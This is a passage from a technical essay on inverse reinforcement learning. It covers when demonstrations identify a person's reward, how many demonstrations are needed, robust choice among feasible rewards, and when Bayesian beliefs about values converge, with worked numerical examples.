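Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution by definition, but it doesn't solve the problem. We can give the same 2 or 0 one step later, for any action the demonstrator takes in state 1 or state 2, adjusted for the extra step of discounting. Every action in a given state then earns the same amount, so the choices made there don't reveal it, and the two rewards remain indistinguishable. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, this is a change to v that averages out under the old transition probabilities but not under the new ones.

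Changing the discount factor is just as dangerous. In the column, let Φ be 10 on the highest of the three inner squares and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto that square from below now adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. After discounting, these cancel exactly when γ is 0.9, but a learner that plans with γ = 0.8 gains 9 − 8 = 1 from every trip up and back. Its best policy is to go up and down for ever, which is worth about 2.8 from the middle, compared with 0.8 for heading to the bottom. With γ = 0.89 it would still head for the bottom, but if Φ is 100 instead of 10, it goes up and down for ever.

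Behavioural studies often find that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better than a constant discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym and k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person prefers to go home. Because the preference changes, it isn't obvious which policy counts as best for this person. Skalse and Abate show that even unlimited demonstrations from such agents generally don't contain enough information to find the optimal policy. The reassuring result for an unchanged task therefore depends on exponential discounting, and the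 people whose values we want to learn probably don't discount that way.

### Watching the same reward in several settings

Two rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment may be distinguishable in another. In the two-state example, let x be the payoff for state 1 and y the payoff for state 2. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β reveals how much better a is than b through how often it chooses each. Adding this difference to b's payoff of 0.9 gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 in the original environment. A demonstrator with the same reward gives 0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8 in the environment where a leads to state 1 with probability 0.9. The only solution to both equations is x = 2 and y = 0.

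Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for maximum-entropy demonstrators and rewards that depend on state and action. Two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities. For each demonstrator, the formula above gives the reward in terms of an unknown v, which has one value per state. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation per state-action pair, so 100 states and 4 actions give 400 equations in 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which no behaviour can reveal in a task that never ends.

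In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an exact test, which a computer can run, for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The test puts the transition probabilities and discount factors into a matrix, whose rank (the number of independent equations) must be 2n − 1 for n states. They tried it on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent slips to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The environments passed, and the reward was recovered correctly up to a constant. Environments that differed only in their discount factor also passed. For demonstrators who are optimal instead of random, Cao and colleagues report an earlier result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that several well-chosen environments identify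 a reward on states up to scale and an added constant.

Varying only the discount factor can reveal the expected reward of each action in each state, but not how much of it comes from each possible next state. A patient and an impatient demonstrator would both value action a at 1 in the original two-state environment, so neither's demonstrations would show which state gives the reward. To prepare a machine for new transition probabilities, we need demonstrations in which those probabilities vary, or a good reason to believe that the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

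The environments should also differ substantially. Suppose our estimate of a's worth in the second environment is off by 0.01. If the chance of reaching state 1 there is 0.9, the estimated gap between x and y is off by 0.025. If the chance is 0.51, the gap is off by 1, half its true size. The reward is identifiable in both cases, but when the chance is 0.51, identifiability is useful only with extremely precise data.

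Some parts of a reward function stay hidden no matter how many demonstrators we watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks with an exogenous variable, which is one the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. If a farmer enjoys sunshine for its own sake, this doesn't change any decision on the farm, because no decision affects how much the sun shines.

Demonstrations can't show how much a reward depends on things the demonstrators can't affect, such as the sun, but this often doesn't matter because the learner can't affect them either. Rolland and colleagues give a second test, also based on a matrix's rank, for whether every reward that fits the demonstrators leads to the best policy in a particular new environment. It succeeds exactly when watching another demonstrator in that environment wouldn't narrow the set of possible rewards any further. On a grid with changing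 wind, four demonstrators under different wind conditions were enough to plan well under others, although the reward remained unidentified. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the matrix had a rank of 552 when identification needed 799, but two demonstrators were still enough to plan for a third environment with much larger random shocks. The guarantee wouldn't hold for a machine that could influence the wind or the market, because it would need the part of the reward that the demonstrators' choices hadn't revealed.

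Extra assumptions can also make the reward identifiable. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), and the demonstrations then identified it exactly. Another option is to ask people to compare short pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person's errors follow exactly the Boltzmann pattern with known β, unlimited comparisons identify the reward of every possible step. For example, with β = 1, a person who chooses reaching state 1 over nothing happening in 88 per cent of comparisons values reaching it at log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. This removes the ambiguity in the two-state example using a single environment, but it depends entirely on the assumed pattern of errors.

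The weak point of learning from several demonstrators is the assumption that they share a reward. Two people who differ in patience probably also differ in what they want, and their behaviour can't show that they want the same things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single demonstrator whose surroundings change over time. That seems more realistic, as long as the person's aims stay the same.

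### When nobody knows how the demonstrator plans

So far we have assumed that we know how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. Even if we know the policy π perfectly, we only know that p(R) = π.

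This places no restriction on R, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. A person walking down the column may want to reach the bottom and be good at getting there, want to reach the top and be very bad at it, or want nothing and walk down out of habit.

The natural response is that some of these explanations are absurd, and that a learner should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity favours the wrong explanations. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains the policy, since one can apply the planner to the reward. And once a program has the policy, a few more lines turn it into a degenerate pair, such as:

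- a planner that always follows the policy, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
- a planner that takes whatever pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for each action the person in fact takes;
- a planner that takes whatever pays least at once, with a reward of −1 for each of those actions.

These pairs can therefore be only a few lines longer than the shortest explanation. A realistic account of a person should be much longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify such effects and settle what counts as a bias. Cultures and individuals disagree about that, and even the same person can disagree with themselves at different times. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative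 arguments that a realistic account is much longer, and state the claim as a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and finding one would already solve most of the problem.

Reversing all the signs causes a problem even without the conjecture. The negative of the true reward can be paired with a planner that flips the sign of any reward it receives and then acts as the true planner would. The two flips cancel, so this pair produces the same behaviour as the true pair in every environment, and the methods of the previous subsection can't tell them apart. The reversed pair is at most a few lines longer, but a machine that acted on its reward would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

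A preference for simplicity could resolve the sign problem if the true pair is shorter than the sign-flipped one, even by a few lines. A common form of simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit, so if the two sign flips took 10 extra bits, it would favour the true pair by about 1,000 to 1, and no later observation would change those odds. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a suitably rigged language the true explanation is the shortest of all, and nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable. The same prior also worsens the problem of the degenerate pairs, because if the realistic account is thousands of bits longer than they are, it receives almost no probability.

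Another objection is that people infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for them, because an answer is more behaviour, and taking it at face value is an assumption about the planner. People's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, but taking them at face value may still be a very good assumption.

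The result rules out learning values from behaviour when simplicity is the only assumption, but leaves open the possibility of learning them with modest further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about the planner and reward will let data determine the rest, and point to an attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic errors. Skalse and Abate reported in 2024 that Rohin Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps.

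### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Most IRL algorithms return one reward from the feasible set as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across it. The size of that loss also shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose or the learner should collect more before acting.

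In the two-state example with the new chance of 0.9, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 2. Depending on the reward function, a is worth from 0.2 to 1.8, and b is worth 0.9. Always choosing a can lose up to 0.7 compared with the best action, and always choosing b up to 0.9. To limit this loss, a learner can pick a with a probability of about 56 per cent, which reduces the worst expected loss to 0.39. A learner that instead maximised its guaranteed reward would always choose b, which is worth 0.9 whatever the true reward function is. This may be the better criterion for a system that should avoid bad outcomes above all.

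Lazzati and Metelli also test the approach on how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. A simulated person called Alice travels along a three-lane road and values the balls, squares and triangles on it at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values, but it has six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Alice's true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. The rewards that fit the feedback allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't tell which policy she prefers. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward from the feasible set has a worst-case error of 1.64.

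Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds this midpoint efficiently from finite data, but it is designed to compare two policies. Choosing a whole policy robustly can be a much harder optimisation problem. The approach also needs the true reward to be in the feasible set, and a wrong model of the demonstrator can exclude it. Widening the set to allow for more kinds of planner makes this exclusion less likely but raises the worst-case loss. If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, every reward is feasible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that any policy the learner then follows, however cautious, loses at least half as much under some reward as the worst possible policy could.

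## How many demonstrations it takes to learn a reward

The number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward function depends mostly on how much each one reveals about it. Collecting more doesn't help if demonstrations can't identify the function.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between moving down and moving up. Moving down is worth θ more, and the demonstrator picks it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). After 85 moves down in 100 demonstrations, the natural estimate of θ is log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. Its precision depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with θ. For this choice it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the two moves are equally likely and about 0.13 at 85 per cent. The information from independent demonstrations adds up, and for large n the standard error of a good estimate is about

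1/√(n × information per demonstration).

Estimating a reward to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 demonstrations if each provides 1 unit of information, and about 100 million if each provides one millionth of a unit.

Both figures can apply to the same data. A lorry driver might make four near-even lane choices on every trip, all of which depend on one preference. Each trip then provides 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit of information about that preference. On one trip in 250,000, the brakes fail and the driver has to steer into a hedge or a ditch. If that choice is also near-even, a trip provides on average 0.25/250,000, or one millionth, of a unit of information about the preference behind it. A standard error of 0.1 requires 400 near-even choices, and the brakes fail about 400 times in 100 million trips.

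Even a situation that comes up every day can provide little information. If the driver prefers one option by 14, they take the other about once in a million times, and the information is again about one in a million. The data soon show which option the driver prefers, but give little evidence of whether the gap is 14 or 20. The size of the gap matters if a machine later has to weigh a small risk of the bad option against some other drawback.

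### Fitting a reward to finite data

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this kind of calculation to long sequences of choices. They fit the maximum-entropy model from the previous section, where λ is the weight of the randomness bonus. For their main bounds, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as fuel used and minutes late. The learner knows λ and how the environment works, and looks for the feature weights that minimise

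(best achievable value under the reward) − (average total reward of the demonstrations),

where the best value includes the randomness bonus. This is a min-max problem because the best value is itself a maximum over policies. For the choice between down and up with λ = 1, the expression is log(1 + e^θ) − 0.85θ, and its minimum is at 1.73, as before.

Maximum likelihood picks the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it agrees with the min-max method when data are unlimited. On finite data the two still agree if each action always leads to the same outcome, but otherwise chance can make their estimates differ. Suppose action a leads to state 1 half the time and action b never does. In 100 demonstrations the person picks each action 50 times, and a leads to state 1 on 30 occasions instead of the expected 25. Maximum likelihood uses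 only the choices and estimates the value of state 1 as 0. The min-max method fits the 30 visits, which would require the person to choose a 60 per cent of the time, and estimates the value as 0.81. In this example the min-max method needs three times as many demonstrations for the same precision.

In return, the min-max method is easier to compute, because its problem is convex and a search that keeps going downhill ends at the best answer. The maximum likelihood problem is no longer convex when outcomes are uncertain. In a two-step example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find two rewards with losses of 1.29 and 1.48, and the reward halfway between them has a higher loss than either, 1.64. They leave open whether any method is both as precise as possible and practical to compute.

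### The 1/n rate

Earlier bounds for this kind of imitation fell as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for two measures of error. One is the KL divergence of the learner's trajectories from the expert's, beyond what the best reward in the class would leave. The other is the squared error in the feature weights, with each direction multiplied by the curvature of the min-max expression. This curvature is λ times the Fisher information. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the weighted squared error is at most

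D log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(κn²).

Here B bounds the sum of the features along a trajectory, and κ is the smallest curvature in any direction. D is an effective number of parameters, which equals λd if the expert's reward is in the class and actions have deterministic outcomes. Randomness in the outcomes makes D larger. Dividing the bound by λ gives the bound on the KL divergence.

The squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, so the error itself falls as 1/√n, no faster than the error of the coin estimate in the first section. But reducing the KL divergence tenfold now takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many.

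Unlike consistency alone, this result bounds the error at a given n, but only above a minimum n proportional to 1/κ. For the lorry driver, κ is about one in a million, so the guarantee applies only after millions of trips. A second version has no minimum n, but its bound still has κ in the denominator and includes an extra factor that grows with the range of allowed rewards. If the curvature in some direction is exactly zero, one can drop that direction and keep the guarantee for the rest. A curvature of one in a million is harder to handle, because the direction is identifiable and has to be kept.

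Requiring a minimum curvature resembles λ-strong faithfulness in causal inference, which also excludes effects too small to detect. But curvature is easier to check, because the learner can compute it for any candidate reward from its knowledge of the environment, without more data. The learner can then tell which weights the demonstrations give little information about.

No method can beat the 1/n rate, even if the true weights are already known to lie in some tiny region. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when n is large enough, every estimator has at least a 50 per cent chance of a weighted squared error of cλd/n or more for some weights in that region. Their proof places at least 8^d candidate rewards in the region, far enough apart that an accurate estimator could identify the right one, but so similar in behaviour that n demonstrations can't reliably distinguish them.

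This lower bound matches the upper bound, up to logarithms and constants, when outcomes are certain and the expert's reward is in the class. But the constants are far apart. The proof gives a c of about 0.00015, so for one weight, λ = 1 and 100 demonstrations, the lower bound is about 0.0000015, while the usual large-sample approximation gives 0.01.

### Errors that hardly count

Weighting by curvature makes it possible to prove a single rate for all directions, but it also hides large errors. By the large-sample formula, 100 trips give a standard error of 0.1 for the lane preference and 100 for the brake-failure preference. After weighting, each contributes 0.01 to the expected squared error. An error of 100 in the second preference therefore counts for no more than an error of 0.1 in the first. (Any sensible limit on the rewards would keep the error below 100, but then the limit would be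 all the learner knew about that preference.)

The KL divergence between expert and learner can also be very small when the learner has an important preference backwards. Suppose the driver steers into the hedge in 99 per cent of brake failures, while the learner chooses the ditch in 99 per cent. The divergence is 4.5 nats per brake failure, but only about 0.00002 nats per trip because brake failures are so rare. Error in estimating the lane preference from 1,000 trips typically adds 0.0005 nats, about 28 times as much.

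A single brake failure in the data would probably correct the mistake, since it takes far fewer observations to learn which option someone strongly prefers than to learn how strongly they prefer it. But the chance that 1,000 trips include a brake failure is 0.4 per cent.

### Estimating the whole set of rewards

Other researchers have measured error over the whole feasible set. An early lower bound by Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, was of order S log S for S states, but concerned picking one reward from a finite list. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require that every reward in the true set have a counterpart in the estimated set, and the reverse, that differs by at most ε at every state, action and step. With A actions and H steps,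 they prove that the worst case takes on the order of

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

samples. An algorithm that samples every state, action and step equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

Those factors and the constants are again large. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 1 per cent, the lower bound is about 7 million samples and the upper bound about 3 trillion. Each sample is one transition from a simulator that can start in any state, not a demonstration, and the main theorems assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy. Metelli and colleagues therefore count the samples needed to learn the environment, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume the environment is known and count demonstrations.

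An accurate estimate of the feasible set also doesn't make the set smaller, and assumptions that narrow it can make it much harder to estimate. Suppose an expert always picks action a over action b. Action a leads to state 1 with probability 50.1 per cent and otherwise to state 2, while b leads to each with equal probability. If rewards depend only on the state, state 1 must be at least as good as state 2. A learner that estimates the 50.1 per cent as 49.9 concludes the opposite, and it takes about a million samples of a for the difference from one half to reach two standard errors. If rewards may also depend on the action, the same error has little effect. With a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2, a bonus of 0.002 for choosing a is enough to explain the expert's choice under the mistaken estimate. Metelli and colleagues show that small estimation errors can change the feasible set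 abruptly under several common restrictions, including rewards that depend only on the state.

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes instead of the simulator. They average the error over the states that some chosen policy visits. If the data are full expert trajectories and the chosen policy is the expert's own, the number of episodes needed is at most of order H³S²/ε², ignoring logarithms. For a different policy, the number grows with a sum over every state, action and step of how often the policy reaches that combination divided by how often the data do. If the policy takes an action in 10 per cent of episodes and the data contain it in one of 100,000, that action adds 10,000 to the sum. There is no guarantee if the data never contain an action that the policy takes.

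Actions that the expert rarely takes cause a separate difficulty. If the expert is assumed to be optimal, every action it takes must be among the best, so missing one changes the feasible set. If the expert takes an action in a state once in a thousand times, about 3,000 visits to that state are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. For some kinds of data, Zhao and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for every action the expert uses.

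The algorithm lowers the estimated reward where there is little data, which keeps a planner from choosing actions because their rewards were overestimated. The estimate is close to a true feasible reward that gives the same values to the states and the same shortfalls to the actions the expert avoids. But the demonstrations don't determine those values and shortfalls, and the guarantee doesn't identify the expert's.

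### Imitating well with the reward unknown

Imitating the expert requires less knowledge than learning the reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a policy that matches the expert's average feature totals earns as much as the expert, whatever the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this to bound the learner's shortfall directly. Their bound falls as 1/√n, apart from a bias due to the randomness bonus, and doesn't depend on the smallest curvature.

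Adversarial imitation learning alternates between finding a reward that distinguishes the learner from the expert and improving the learner's policy under that reward. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove an error bound of order 1/K + 1/N after K practice episodes and N expert trajectories, even for experts with stochastic policies. This error includes a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy and a quadratic penalty on the reward, both of fixed strength.

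Without the penalties, the best possible rates are different. Zhou and colleagues cite results by Dylan Foster and colleagues showing that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε trajectories from a deterministic expert, but 1/ε² from a random one in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 trajectories versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Weakening the penalties brings the problem closer to plain imitation, but the bounds then grow in inverse proportion to the penalties' strength. If the penalties have to shrink in proportion to ε, both requirements return to order 1/ε². With or without the penalties, a small gap between learner and expert doesn't mean that the learned reward describes what the expert wants.

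How useful the data are therefore depends on the task. In the two-state example of the previous section, with payoffs between 0 and 2, the robust approach of Lazzati and Metelli left a worst-case loss of 0.39 for planning in the new environment. For imitation, the worst-case loss is 0, because the learner knows the expert's policy exactly and can copy it. If the task is to recover the two payoffs, the safest guess is 1 for each, and both guesses can be off by 1.

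In the lorry driver example, the difference would show if a company used the learned reward in a system that takes over only when the brakes fail. Every use would then depend on the preference that ordinary trips give little evidence about, and a system that had learned it backwards would choose the ditch every time. Recording more ordinary trips would correct this very slowly. For a near-even choice, 400 demonstrations in a driving simulator that starts with failed brakes carry as much information as 100 million ordinary trips, provided that drivers behave in the simulator as they would on the road.

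## How a Bayesian learner's beliefs about values concentrate

A Bayesian learner doesn't have to pick one reward function from the many that fit its data. It starts from a prior, and after each observation it multiplies a candidate's probability by the chance that this candidate gave to what happened, then rescales so that the total is 1. The result is the posterior. For a reward function R,

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(data | R).

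The last factor, the likelihood, depends on a model of how people act on their rewards. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to a 2007 algorithm that assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

In the column of five squares, suppose the reward is either at the bottom or at the top, with γ = 0.9 and β = 10. From the middle square, a demonstrator moves towards the reward 85 per cent of the time, so each move down multiplies the odds of "bottom" against "top" by about 5.5. A learner that starts at even odds reaches about 170 to 1 after three such moves.

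### How long an unlikely truth takes to catch up

On a logarithmic scale, each observation adds to the odds instead of multiplying them. If "bottom" is true, the average amount added is the KL divergence between the two predictions, which is 1.19 nats for a move from the middle square. A truth that starts at odds of one to a million has to make up ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, so about 12 moves bring it level. Most observations of people carry far less information:

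| Average evidence per observation | Observations to reach even odds from 1 to 1,000 | From 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 nats | 6 | 12 |
| 0.001 nats | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 0.000001 nats | 6.9 million | 13.8 million |

A Bayesian learner's beliefs take a thousand times longer to concentrate if the observations are a thousand times less informative, whereas a prior a thousand times more favourable only halves the time. Two reward functions differ by about 0.001 nats if one predicts a move down 85 per cent of the time and the other 83.4 per cent. The difference falls to 0.000001 nats if the second predicts it 84.95 per cent of the time.

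These figures are averages. After 13,800 observations that each provide an average of 0.001 nats of evidence, the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 5.3 nats, so in roughly one run in six the odds against the true hypothesis are still 190 to 1 or more.

Evidence can also come from rare but very informative events. For the lorry driver of the previous section, three brake failures are enough to overcome odds of a million to one about the hedge and the ditch, but it takes about 770,000 trips to observe that many.

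A learner that chooses its own observations can look for informative ones, but there is a limit to how fast its beliefs can concentrate. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers learners that explore an environment to find its best policy. However they explore, the posterior probability that any policy other than the true best one is optimal can't shrink faster in the long run than e^(−Γt), where t is the number of episodes and Γ depends on the environment.

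### The theorems of Doob and Schwartz

In 1949, Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem on when posteriors converge to the truth. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is drawn from the learner's own prior, that it then generates independent observations, and that different hypotheses predict different distributions of data. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as observations accumulate.

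A Bayesian learner can't expect its probability for a hypothesis to rise or to fall, because today's probability is the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow. Such a sequence of probabilities is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 almost surely converges. Because the learner could tell from unlimited data whether the hypothesis is true, the limit can only be 0 or 1.

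Doob's theorem requires very little of the prior, but its guarantee is correspondingly weak. The guarantee covers a set of truths to which the prior gives a total probability of 1, and as *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) points out, the theorem doesn't identify that set. Miller mentions the extreme case of a prior that puts all its weight on one point. The theorem holds for a machine that is certain from the start that people want to reach the top of the column, because the machine will be right in the only case it considers possible.

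Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem instead assumes a fixed truth and has two conditions. First, for every ε > 0, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses within KL divergence ε of the truth. Second, for any given neighbourhood of the truth, there must be statistical tests that separate the truth from everything outside that neighbourhood, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly. The posterior then concentrates on the truth with probability 1 under the distribution that generates the data. Miller's *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) treats this as the main improvement on Doob.

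The log-likelihood of a hypothesis within ε of the truth falls behind the truth's by at most ε nats per observation on average. The tests ensure that hypotheses further away fall behind at some faster rate, so the posterior eventually concentrates on the nearby ones, however little prior weight they had.

### What the theorem promises for reward functions

Mandyam and colleagues prove what they describe as the first result of this kind for Bayesian IRL. Their algorithm, KD-BIRL, estimates the likelihood from other tasks in which the experts' reward functions are known, instead of assuming a formula for how experts behave. An action counts as likely under R if experts with rewards similar to R often took it. The prior must satisfy Schwartz's condition on KL divergence, and the set of possible rewards must be closed and bounded. As the demonstrations of the new task and the data from the other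 tasks both grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on the equivalence class of the true reward, meaning all rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

Within that class, the data do not change the odds between reward functions. In the two-state example from earlier sections, a reward of 2 for state 1 and a reward of 2 for state 2 produce identical demonstrations. If the prior odds between them are 3 to 1, the posterior odds are still 3 to 1 after a billion demonstrations.

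Mandyam and colleagues state that their theorem gives no rate of convergence. The likelihood estimate also converges only if the known rewards cover the whole space of possible rewards, and the experiments used only two to four known rewards. On a 5-by-5 grid, the average reward under the posterior still led an agent to the right corner but was wrong for some other squares. The algorithm did better in a simulation of sepsis treatment, where it generally matched or beat two other methods with fewer than 1,000 demonstrations.

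### Contraction rates

A contraction rate describes how fast the posterior concentrates around the truth. A sequence εₙ is a contraction rate if, for every sequence Mₙ that grows without bound, however slowly, the posterior probability of hypotheses further than Mₙεₙ from the truth goes to zero. For learning a coin's bias from n flips with a sensible prior, εₙ is 1/√n. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a consistent posterior always has some contraction rate, so knowing only that a rate exists tells us nothing beyond consistency.

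As with the classifiers in the second section, the rate can be very slow when there are many inputs. For an unknown function of p inputs with smoothness α, the best possible worst-case rate is n^(−1/(2 + p/α)). With α = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data for two inputs and a trillion times as much for twenty.

Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, argue that such worst cases are too pessimistic. They study learners of probability distributions, such as image generators. If the distributions come from a prior that concentrates on well-separated clusters, the average error falls roughly as √(k/n), where k measures how spread out the prior is and n is the amount of data. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 100 times as much data, regardless of the number of inputs. But their learner knows the true prior, which nobody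 has for human values, so the result shares the weakness of Doob's theorem.

### Whose certainty is it?

Under Doob's theorem, the learner assigns probability zero to never finding the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that this is arrogant, because the learner is just as certain of success when the problem is hopeless.

The certainty is mostly justified for a coin or a die. David Freedman proved in 1963 that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, a learner whose prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis will converge on the truth, whatever it is. He also showed that such a prior is not enough when there are infinitely many outcomes. For any two hypotheses, there is then a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the first, yet leads the learner to become certain of the second when the first is true.

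This can happen because a hypothesis may be close to the truth in the ordinary sense, matching it on the first thousand outcomes, while giving almost no probability to the rest. When one of the remaining outcomes occurs, the hypothesis loses nearly all its weight. Schwartz's condition rules this out by measuring closeness with the KL divergence. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found failures in a more natural problem, locating the centre of a symmetric distribution whose shape was also unknown. The posterior could keep swinging between two wrong answers.

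Belot's own example is a learner that sees a sequence of zeros and ones and has to judge whether it is periodic. Suppose that, whatever finite sequence the learner has seen, more data could still change its mind. Then we can show it a repeating pattern until it thinks the sequence is probably periodic, break the pattern until it changes its mind, and repeat this forever. Belot proves that such a learner fails on typical sequences, in a topological sense of "typical", even though it assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails.

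Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that Belot's argument works only against Bayesians who accept countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, a learner can consistently think that it might never find the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that such credences are deceptive and that calling them modest is problematic. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, defend Belot against a different reply, which they think attacks conditions that Belot never endorsed. Simon Huttegger has argued that most of the worry disappears if we read convergence as a claim about large but finite amounts of data.

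Huttegger's reading seems the most useful one for value learning. After finitely many observations, a learner can be 90 per cent sure and expect to be wrong one time in ten. But that error rate is the learner's own estimate, and it matches the real one only if the prior matches how often people have each set of values. A designer therefore can't use the learner's confidence as independent evidence that it will succeed.

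### Does value learning converge by construction?

Some supporters of value learning argue that it must converge. A machine that aims to do what people want, but is uncertain what that is, has a reason to find out. Bayesian updating will then correct its mistakes, as long as its prior isn't completely wrong. On this view, language models already supply an excellent prior, because they contain so much information about what people care about.

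The prior doesn't have to be accurate, but a better one reduces the number of observations needed to overcome it. If each observation provides 0.001 nats of evidence, a language model that raises the starting odds of the true values from one in a million to one in ten reduces that number from about 13,800 to 2,300. The prior matters even more within an equivalence class, where all the candidate values predict the same demonstrations. A language model could help the learner choose among these values when demonstrations can't, but if it favored the wrong ones, no demonstration would correct the error.

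The main gap in the argument is that convergence needs a steady supply of informative data, and a machine that acts well given its beliefs may stop collecting them. In the assistance game from the first section, asking is worthwhile only until the machine gives one location a 90 per cent probability of being the goal. Suppose its prior gives 95 per cent to the top and the goal is at the bottom. The prior satisfies Schwartz's condition, and one question would correct the mistake. But under the machine's beliefs, asking has an expected value of 0.81 and walking straight to the top has one of 0.855, so it never asks. If it can't observe the reward, it makes the same mistake every time.

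Doob's theorem also assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which the observations are independent but have different distributions, and the theorem's conclusion fails. The theorem therefore does not cover a machine that changes the situations in which it observes people, unless someone proves a version that does.

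Some methods don't converge to the person's reward even in theory. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on behaviour for which the rewards are known, and proves that with unlimited training its output converges to the average reward under the posterior. In the two-state example, suppose half the people value state 1 at 2 and state 2 at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Their behaviour is identical, so the model converges to a reward of 1 for each state. Nobody has this reward, but it is the best single reward to plan with on average.

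All of this still assumes that the hypotheses include the true reward and a correct model of people. A posterior can concentrate just as firmly when they don't, as explained in the next section.

### Why a simple wrong answer can lead for a long time

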